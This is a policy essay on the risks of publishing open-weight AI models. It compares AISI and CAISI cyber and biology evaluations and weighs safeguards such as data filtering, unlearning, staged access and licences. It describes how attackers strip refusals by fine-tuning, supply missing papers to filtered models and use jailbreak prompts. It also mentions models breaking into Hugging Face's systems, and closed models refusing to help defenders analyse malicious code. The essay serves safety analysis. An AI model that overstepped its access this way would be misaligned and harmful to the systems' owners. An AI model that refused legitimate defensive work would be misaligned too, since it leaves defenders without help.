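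The new framework's baseline is not quite consistent. In cybersecurity, Meta asks whether an attack becomes much cheaper or faster than it would be "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so the baseline excludes Chinese frontier models. But in the glossary, Meta defines an uplift study as one whose control group can use textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If Meta gave the control group a strong Chinese model, an American model could show no uplift and still be very dangerous. Readers of Meta's reports therefore need to know what the control group had.

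Meta is also the company where this is most likely to matter soon. In August 2026 it published the weights of its Muse Glimmer model. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports that it also promised to publish the weights of a version of the more advanced Muse Spark within weeks. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes a media campaign in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emphasised the battle against Chinese rivals. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he also said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether the company met them. A board with that power could insist on a fixed baseline.

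### How small additions reach a large total

A rule based only on marginal risk has a further weakness, which an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose researchers can measure what share of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a given model's help, and the share is 20% with the best open model. Suppose also that experts agree no one should publish a model with which more than a third would succeed. Each developer, however, publishes its model if it adds no more than three percentage points to the share for the best open model already available.

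| Release | Developer | Novices who succeed | Added to the best existing open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 20% | |
| 1 | American | 23% | 3 points |
| 2 | Chinese | 26% | 3 points |
| 3 | American | 29% | 3 points |
| 4 | Chinese | 32% | 3 points |
| 5 | American | 35% | 3 points |

Every release passes, and each company can truthfully say that its own release changed little, but the fifth release crosses the limit. If a new model appears every two months, that happens after ten months.

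This would be hard to notice in time. A trial would need almost 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 23% at the usual level of statistical significance. The Cambridge trial of novices had 153 people in total. At every step in the table, a trial of ordinary size would most likely find no significant difference from the previous model, and the developer could cite the result as reassurance. Reflection AI's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 had 20 participants, so it is vulnerable to the same problem.

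A developer can fix this fairly cheaply by comparing each new model with the same older model, as well as with its latest rival. Detecting the full rise from 20% to 35% would take about 135 people in each group, which a well-funded company could manage. A control group with no AI would be better still, because it would show how much the model helps in total.

Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern in their own study and advise releasers to consider absolute risk too, because many small advances by different open models could together reach High or Critical capability without any single large jump. OpenAI considered both marginal and absolute risk in its decision on gpt-oss, since it also judged the model against the High threshold. A company that cites only the marginal finding as a precedent would be leaving out OpenAI's assessment of absolute risk.

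Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data. A marginal-risk rule makes waiting too long more likely, because it divides one alarming change into several that look harmless. But a fixed limit chosen too early, on poor tests, could block models that turn out to be safe.

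The table also doesn't show how much the American releases mattered. If the Chinese developer would have reached 35% by itself two months later, the fifth release brought the danger forward by two months. If the developer learned from the American weights, or hurried because of them, the effect was larger. Because open models eventually catch up with closed ones, an American company that publishes a very strong model mainly makes that level of capability openly available sooner.

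### How far open models trail

The best public estimate of that wait comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests both kinds of model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

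AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, that were likely the leading open models when they came out. For each, it used two kinds of test to find the earliest closed models that did about as well, then counted the months between the release dates.

The first kind consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or breaking a code. The easiest were meant for a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the eight hardest normally need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

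The other tests were cyber ranges, which the models had to attack without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when new. AISI trusts the ranges less than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it hacked poorly or because it struggled to sustain a long plan. The ranges had no active defenders, so progress on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

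The estimate may slightly understate what the open models can do, since AISI made no special effort to get the most out of them. Their safeguards hardly interfered; when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. Using open models would also save an attacker money. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about seventy with V4-Pro, although the extra attempts would help less if the model kept failing at the same step.

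The lag in months between open and closed models is a poor measure of the gap in their abilities. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before those gains. If open models lag by four to seven months, one would match the April models between August and November, but AISI cautioned that its results did not predict this. A later joint test by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

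There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or potentially harmful biology. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, which weakens that part of the comparison. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the gap in general ability at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. These figures are roughly consistent, but the cyber estimate may not apply to biology, because a developer can remove virology papers from a model's training data and still produce an excellent programmer.

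AISI calls the gap a preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have something similar without safeguards. An American company barely shortens this time if it publishes a model no better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but eliminates it if the model equals the best closed systems. American open models therefore differ too much in marginal risk to be judged as one category.

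### Would American models displace Chinese ones?

The argument so far has been that an American release might do little harm. Some supporters go further and say it would make the world safer, because people would use American models in place of less guarded Chinese ones. Hedlin (2026) makes this case in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, published in Tech Policy Press.

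Hedlin accepts that users can often strip the guardrails from open models and that nobody can recall a model once it is released. But he thinks the US would make things worse by leaving open models to China. Chinese models would keep spreading, and closed American ones could not replace them, because open models are often cheaper and many organisations want to modify a model or keep their data in-house. The US has strong safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. He argues that this makes it better placed to work out how to remove dangerous abilities and build lasting guardrails, and that new American releases would carry those methods to other countries.

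He also argues that if both countries publish frontier open models, they can make comparable promises about safety. If only China does, he says, an American proposal to regulate these models may look like an attempt to hold back China's industry.

The market part of the argument has some support. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Many developers clearly want cheap, open models, and an American one could win some of them over. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its rankings leave out anyone who runs a model on their own machine. The rankings count the text that models process, so a few heavy users can have a large effect. They also don't show how many developers would switch to an American model.

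OpenAI had published gpt-oss a year before those rankings, and Chinese models still took most of the top places. This is only weak evidence against displacement, because Chinese developers kept publishing stronger models during that year. But it suggests that an American company would have to keep releasing competitive models to displace Chinese ones.

Moving ordinary users from Chinese open models to American ones would have some safety benefits, though these have little to do with the worst attacks. Fewer businesses would depend on models that might contain hidden flaws or that hackers could easily hijack. If someone tried to misuse whatever model was already on their computer, it might be more likely to refuse.

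A determined attacker can choose among all available models. Releasing an American model gives the attacker another option without removing any, because the Chinese weights remain available. Even if every legitimate company switched to American models, a terrorist could still download GLM-5.2. Displacing Chinese models therefore doesn't reduce the risk from this attacker, and the American release increases it if the new model is more useful than the existing ones once modified.

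When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems last summer, Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models. Hall reports that the American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. Supporters of open release can fairly cite this as a reason to have a capable American open model that defenders could use. But it also shows that people who need a particular ability will leave a model with safeguards for one without them, and attackers have at least as much reason to do so.

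Displacement therefore reduces catastrophic risk only if it changes what Chinese developers publish in future. They might release fewer strong models if they lost users, or copy American safeguards if these were easy to adopt and did not hurt performance. Hedlin compares this to the US sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, because China would also suffer from an engineered pandemic. But a government guarding its own warheads has a stronger and more direct interest in safety than a company whose model someone misuses abroad. American researchers could also publish their safeguard methods without publishing a stronger model, which would achieve part of what Hedlin wants at much lower risk.

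There is little direct evidence on any of this. Researchers could check whether Chinese developers delayed or changed a release after a strong American one. They could also examine the thousands of modified models with their safeguards removed to see whether people start building them from American models instead of Chinese ones. That shift would show that displacement had occurred among the users who matter most here, but it would also weaken the claim that American models are safer after publication.

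The argument is also hard to reconcile with low marginal risk. An American model has to be better than Chinese models in some way to win their users, but its marginal risk is low only if it is no better at anything dangerous. A company can try to meet both conditions in biology by leaving out detailed knowledge of pathogens, which most customers would not miss. This is much harder in cybersecurity, because the skills that make a model good at programming also make it good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A company that promises customers the best open coding model in the world therefore can't easily tell safety reviewers that the model adds no risk beyond that of Chinese ones.

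Hedlin wants safer open models and does not ask for weaker safety standards. His proposal for federal payments to open-model developers includes safety criteria. His argument gives the US a reason to publish open models that stay below a fixed limit and to invest in better safeguards for them, but it does not justify raising the limit when a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model.

### When a Chinese model is already over the limit

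A fixed limit is hardest to defend when a rival has already crossed it. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model that gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, and an American company is ready to release a similar one. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. He also dislikes the idea of leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. If the two models are equal, Stoica has a good point, because withholding the American one would deprive its users of some benefit and barely slow an attacker.

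It is hard to know that the two models are equal, and a company eager to sell a finished model will tend to find that they are. The two may have similar average scores while one is better at the step where attackers get stuck, and an attacker who has both can use each for what it does best. There is also some chance that China's government would restrict the Chinese model's distribution or stop its developer from publishing a successor. An American release would make those restrictions less useful.

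A releaser relying on this exception should at least show that the rival's weights can already be downloaded. When AISI published its estimate in July, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3's weights but not yet released them, and a promised release can be delayed. The releaser should also test both models on the same tasks, with the same fine-tuning and tools, and assess each kind of danger separately, because a Chinese model's excellence at hacking does not justify releasing an American model that is excellent at virology. The American model should also be no cheaper or easier for an attacker to run than the Chinese one.

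Few companies could prove all this before launch, and even then the comparison would only justify releasing a model that matched the Chinese one. To release a more capable model, a company would have to show that its improvements did not help attackers, or that its safeguards would still work after attackers downloaded the weights.

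## Safeguards that can survive publication

An American company that wants to publish a model more capable than its Chinese rivals needs safeguards that still work once attackers have the weights. The most common ones don't. OpenAI's researchers removed almost all of gpt-oss's refusals with some extra training. A company can also supply a second program that screens requests and answers, but anyone with the weights can leave it out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint guide from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They still see some use in such programs, which prevent accidents and give honest businesses something to build on.

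The remaining options are to change the information the model contains, make it harder to retrain, publish less of it, delay publication, or rely on legal measures and hosting companies.

### Filtering the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes enormous amounts of text. Later training the model to refuse dangerous requests leaves that knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to uncover it. If the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, the attacker has to teach the model that subject.

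*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text, and for the others they first removed documents that looked relevant to biological weapons.

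Their filter searches each document for terms on a list and passes any that contain fewer than a set number, which clears more than 90% of the text with little computing. The strict version deletes the rest. In a less strict version, which the researchers used only for the last part of training, a small AI classifier checks the flagged documents and keeps those it classifies as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model did.

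The computing required is therefore a minor drawback. A bigger one is that the strict filter deleted about 8% of all documents, many of them harmless. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also warns that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed too much, and have to start again.

The researchers then asked the models biology questions that are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge. Without a list of possible answers to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on common sense, reading and subjects outside biology did not fall.

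The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (a step is one small update of the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as an ordinary business might do, did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly broke the safeguards added after pretraining.

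The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. An attacker with the right papers, or a search tool that finds them, can therefore fill many of the gaps in the model's knowledge without training it further.

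O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the papers could read them without the model, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing, because a novice may need help understanding a paper or noticing that it is the wrong one. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. If the same is true of models, a filtered model would also be worse at finding the right paper. *Open Technical Problems* says nobody had tested this directly in large models.

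Adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking, stopped the filtered models from using the supplied papers. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the papers. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering alone.

These models were much weaker than commercial ones, and the tests covered factual knowledge, not laboratory work. The study shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning the filtered material, but not that it would stop an attacker who uses a frontier model.

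### Later results, for and against

The most encouraging follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), examines model size, using models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for a test to detect, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They also found that hiding individual words and passages, instead of deleting whole documents, did less damage to biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

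Filtering worked better as the models grew. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text could match the filtered model's medical performance with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When the researchers deleted whole documents instead, it needed about a thirtieth. The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, despite a common worry that a model has to understand a danger to avoid it.

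Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others, and the effect again grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost at most about $80 in computing.

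Developers of biological models rely heavily on this safeguard. Evo 2's developers, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues' result is a good reason to doubt that this omission would stop a capable attacker, although they didn't test Evo 2.

They also estimate that an attacker could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100, if suitable text were available. Getting that text is the main obstacle. Anyone can download viral protein sequences from public databases, but somebody has to find, select and check documents about weapons. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of 24,453 documents. The collection and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect a truly dangerous collection to be harder to assemble. They concede that 300 million tokens is not much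 in absolute terms.

Filtering therefore protects a model mainly because replacing the missing text takes expertise. That should stop a novice working alone, unless an expert has already posted a retrained copy.

A careless filter may achieve very little. OpenAI's reduction of biology data in gpt-oss seems to have made almost no difference, judging by how the model compares with o4-mini. Developers rarely say how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't tell a strong filter from a weak one. A developer that wants credit for filtering should publish those details and a comparison with an unfiltered model, even a small one.

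### Why hacking is harder to leave out

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the American developer of the open-weight Inkling models, suggests why biology might be separable from a model's other knowledge. Much biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which materials and conditions work in a procedure. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily deduce them.

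Hacking draws mostly on ordinary programming skill, so a developer could delete every manual on breaking into computers from the training data and still have a model that understands how programs work and fail. The model could test ideas on a computer and learn from the error messages within seconds, whereas a failed experiment in biology can take days. Removing enough text to prevent this would probably ruin the model's ability to program.

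*Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence, so developers releasing open-weight models should not count on it for now. They can at least avoid training a model specifically on hacking exercises, which Thinking Machines says developers often treat as just another benchmark to improve on.

The case for filtering in biology could also weaken. Thinking Machines admits that a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of what the filter removed, and that dangerous and ordinary knowledge may overlap too much to separate cleanly. The models in the filtering studies were too small to reason well, so these studies provide little evidence about whether a stronger model could work out the missing knowledge.

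### Training a model to resist retraining

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge in the model and train it so that attackers have trouble getting that knowledge out. One family of methods, called unlearning, trains a finished model to handle dangerous text badly while behaving normally elsewhere. Circuit breaking, one of these methods, scrambles the model's internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up. Unlearning methods need no new pretraining, so a developer can apply them weeks before release.

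Safeguards meant to survive the publication of a model's weights have held up poorly. Their inventors often report that the defences withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. *Open Technical Problems* reports that when other researchers test them, many fail within dozens of training steps and the best last several hundred. The ones that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning hides dangerous knowledge more than it removes it, which would explain why the knowledge returns so fast. Anyone releasing a model should therefore give little weight to a defence that only its inventors have tested.

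A November 2026 study suggests that the timing may be part of the problem. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, they added one step that used some of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical fine-tuning each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

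| Parameters | Fine-tuning needed, compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|
| 113 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 20 times |

At the largest model size, unlearning after pretraining needed only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone. The new method barely affected general performance, though it somewhat reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

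The trend is impressive, but the absolute amounts of fine-tuning are tiny. The largest model caught up after 2.09 million tokens, which by the usual estimate would take one H100 chip about a minute. Nobody yet knows whether the trend continues to models hundreds of times larger or holds for weapons knowledge. Developers have good reason to try the method in their next pretraining run, but it can't help with models that are already finished.

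### Publishing a weaker model

A company can publish a smaller model and keep its best one on its own servers, which is a crude but fairly reliable safeguard. An attacker can fine-tune the small model to be better at one task, but giving it the general ability of a much larger model would take far more data and computing. Honest users also go without that ability, and some will choose a stronger Chinese model instead.

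A model isn't safe just because it is small, since this year's small models may be more capable than last year's large ones. Whoever releases a model still has to run the worst-case test on the version they will publish.

A more selective approach is to build the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part of the weights, and to cut that part out before publication. Maiwald and colleagues note that an advantage over filtering is that one training run produces two models. Trusted researchers could use the complete one under supervision while everyone else downloads the reduced one. This would suit virology, where many legitimate users need the knowledge that a filter deletes. But Tse and colleagues say researchers have shown this method only at small scale.

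### Giving vetted users access first

Staged access leaves the model unchanged but delays the public release of its weights. Thinking Machines describes a sequence in which a few approved users first send requests to the company's servers, the public then gets monitored access, and the company may eventually publish the weights. Before then, customers can fine-tune the model through a hosted service, which gives them much of the benefit of open weights while the company can still watch for misuse and cut people off. Safety researchers can get deeper access to study how the model fails.

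Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, report that the company cited the model's potential for misuse and had vetted security partners evaluate it first. The company then broadened access and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. An American company therefore can't assume that Chinese companies never accept the disadvantage of staging a release over a few weeks.

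The delay is most useful for cybersecurity, because defenders can use it to patch their software. Human bodies can't be patched in the same way, though governments could use the time to tighten DNA screening or stockpile treatments. Because filtering works better for biology and staged release works better for hacking, anyone releasing a model who is worried about both risks needs both safeguards.

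Staging helps only until a comparable open model appears elsewhere. If open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, attackers will probably already have something as good by the time a company that waits a year releases the weights of a frontier-level model. The monitored stages may also miss the worst users, since a patient attacker can behave well until the weights are public. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it, and without such a rule, a model can advance on schedule regardless of the evidence.

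Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that in high-stakes fields, a company might give the weights only to verified users with approved purposes instead of publishing them. This prevents casual misuse and still lets a hospital or laboratory run the model itself. But one leaked copy would make the model as available as any open-weight release, so the company should approve only as many users as it can trust to protect the files.

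### Licence terms

A licence can forbid harmful uses and require anyone who shares a modified model to pass the ban on. The licence for BigCode's open code-writing model required anyone sharing a version of the model to include the same or similar restrictions and supply a model card at least as good as the original (BigCode, 2023).

Most releasers don't go this far. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of 500 leading models have permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, that allow almost any use. Another 17.8% have custom licences with rules on use. A company can't easily combine the two, because Apache 2.0 grants rights too broad to be legally restricted later.

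Even where restrictions exist, they tend to disappear as people modify models and share the results. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traced which models came from which across 2.14 million Hugging Face repositories. The share of descendants that still showed any sign of the original restrictions halved every 1.31 generations, so only about a fifth would show one after three generations. Losing the notice doesn't necessarily cancel the restrictions legally, but the next user may never learn of the obligation. Some uploaders also attach looser terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes models that started with a ban on commercial use and ended up under a licence that allows nearly everything.

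Enforcement is the larger problem. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's Llama models although the licence prohibited military use. A licence will not deter someone planning a mass killing. It can influence companies with lawyers and assets, and it gives a hosting platform a clear reason to remove a model, but it does not change the weights.

### Checks by hosting platforms

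Most people get open models from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face. These sites can ask for identification before a download, remove models built for harmful purposes, and monitor how customers use models that run on the sites' servers.

Platforms have trouble finding the models that break their rules, because they host millions of uploads and testing even thousands properly takes a lot of computing. Better records would help. Xu and colleagues simulated several policies and found that copying a parent model's terms to its descendants worked only with nearly complete enforcement, because many families of models never had clear terms to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare the terms worked with moderate enforcement. Researchers can also mark weights or compare them statistically to identify a model's ancestor, though a skilled person can defeat these methods.

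*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects more broadly that closing off access moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. This is a fair warning about platform bans. If Hugging Face deleted every model without refusals, copies would still circulate privately and would be harder for researchers to count. But they would also be harder for unskilled attackers to get, so removing the most dangerous versions is still worthwhile.

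### Reducing capability or discouraging misuse

A worst-case test can distinguish measures that reduce what the published model can do from those that only discourage or delay misuse. Testers fine-tune the model for malicious use, give it the relevant papers and a search tool, and then score it. Only the first kind of measure should lower the score.

| Measure | Effect on what attackers can get from the weights | How attackers get past it |
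|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Reduces specialist knowledge, mainly in biology | Collect the missing material, then train on it or supply it with each request |
| Unlearning and similar training after pretraining | Hides knowledge, usually briefly | Fine-tune the model for a few hundred steps or fewer |
| Suppression during pretraining | Reduces knowledge in small models; untested in large ones | Fine-tune for longer than filtering alone would require |
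| Publishing a smaller model | Reduces ability in every subject | Add training and tools, or use another model |
| Vetted access first | None once the weights are public | Wait |
| Licence terms | None | Ignore them |
| Platform checks | None | Get a copy elsewhere |

If a model exceeds the limit for biology, the company can filter the training data, retrain the model and repeat the test to check whether the filtering worked. If the model exceeds the limit for hacking, the only dependable way to make the weights less dangerous is to publish a weaker model. Staged access may justify a somewhat higher limit for hacking if defenders have used the time to fix their systems, but a strict licence or a hosting platform's promise should not change the limit.

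## Testing by the US government

A company that tests its own model and safeguards still has to persuade others to believe the results. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, is the obvious outside tester because it can bring in experts from other agencies and work in classified settings. It has published detailed assessments of several Chinese open-weight models, but there is no public sign that it has done an equivalent assessment of an American one.

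### How CAISI gets a model

CAISI can test an American model before release only if the developer agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release and do joint research with developers. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

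In a 2025 statement, Lutnick gave CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, but the agreements also support testing in classified settings. Classified testing probably matters most for biology and chemistry, where publishing a realistic test question can itself be dangerous. The NSA's secret cyber benchmark under the June 2026 executive order is separate from this testing.

NIST's announcement does not distinguish between open and closed models. Four of the five companies (all except Anthropic) have published open weights. Meta, Nvidia, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines, which also publish weights, are not among the five.

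Once a model's weights are public, CAISI no longer needs an agreement with the developer to test it. It can download the weights and run the model on its own servers. But by then it is too late to prevent the release, so CAISI can only warn people about any dangers it finds.

### What CAISI measures

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the method. Z.ai made the model's weights publicly available on 16 June, and NIST (2026) published the assessment a month later, on 17 July.

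The testers downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer its customers. To check their set-up, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. They then ran nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. The table below gives four of the results, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
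|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench is the most informative of these for catastrophic risk. For each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

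CAISI combines scores from different benchmarks with item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. For the overall scale, it used 35 models and 15 benchmarks. On CAISI's charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task 20% of the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 71% of the time. Overall, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. At hacking, it scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI had also found a four-month gap on its short hacking tasks.

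The testers also checked which requests GLM-5.2 would refuse. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and well-known trick prompts tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without a stated bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

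These refusal tests are of limited use for judging open weights because CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals or fine-tune it for misuse. CAISI describes the results as a lower bound because they measure misuse through prompting alone. The biology test also scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a model that gave long, wrong instructions would score worse than one that gave a short, correct hint.

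The comparison with American models partly reflects the difference between open and closed models. In the refusal tests, the American models ran with their companies' filters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a user's own machine. An American open model would also run without its company's filters there, so the results don't show that American open models are safer than Chinese ones.

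CAISI's public work on chemistry is newer. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it built with CAISI. Experts chose its 600 questions, on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds, because the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale reported that about 30 frontier models got roughly half the questions right, and the best about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. For an open-weight release, accuracy matters more than this willingness to answer. Scale keeps the questions away from developers so that models can't learn the answers.

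CAISI's public material on biology is mostly guidance. An earlier NIST draft on managing misuse had separate appendices for chemical and biological risks and for cyber risks. In November 2026 the agency asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). CAISI may well have done more in classified settings, but it has not published a trial showing how much an open model helps novices with biological work, which is what a releaser would most like to compare with its own results.

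### The run of Chinese assessments

The series began in September 2025 with three DeepSeek models. CAISI compared them with four American models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss (MeriTalk, 2025), on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

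In the security tests, one DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as American models to be hijacked, meaning that it followed malicious instructions an attacker had slipped into its input. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests in the jailbreaking tests, which use trick prompts to get around refusals, compared with 8% for American models. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports both figures. They treat the American models as a group, so neither is a score for gpt-oss. Hijacking also mainly endangers the person using the model, and the gap in jailbreaking results matters little once an attacker can remove the refusals from either model.

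CAISI also compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with gpt-oss, this time on popularity. NIST reported that a month after release, the Chinese model had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. NIST estimated its score on CTF-Archive at 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini's and less than half of GPT-5.5's 71%. All three American models in the score table were closed, and the table for GLM-5.2 includes no American open model either.

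The assessment of Kimi K3 is the closest public example of a government testing an open-weight model before its weights were released. Moonshot launched the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK's AISI published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two agencies could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

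Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. (In CAISI's own GLM-5.2 report, that model scored 21.4%, so a gap of two or three points between reports means little.) Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running arbitrary code, while the best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in.

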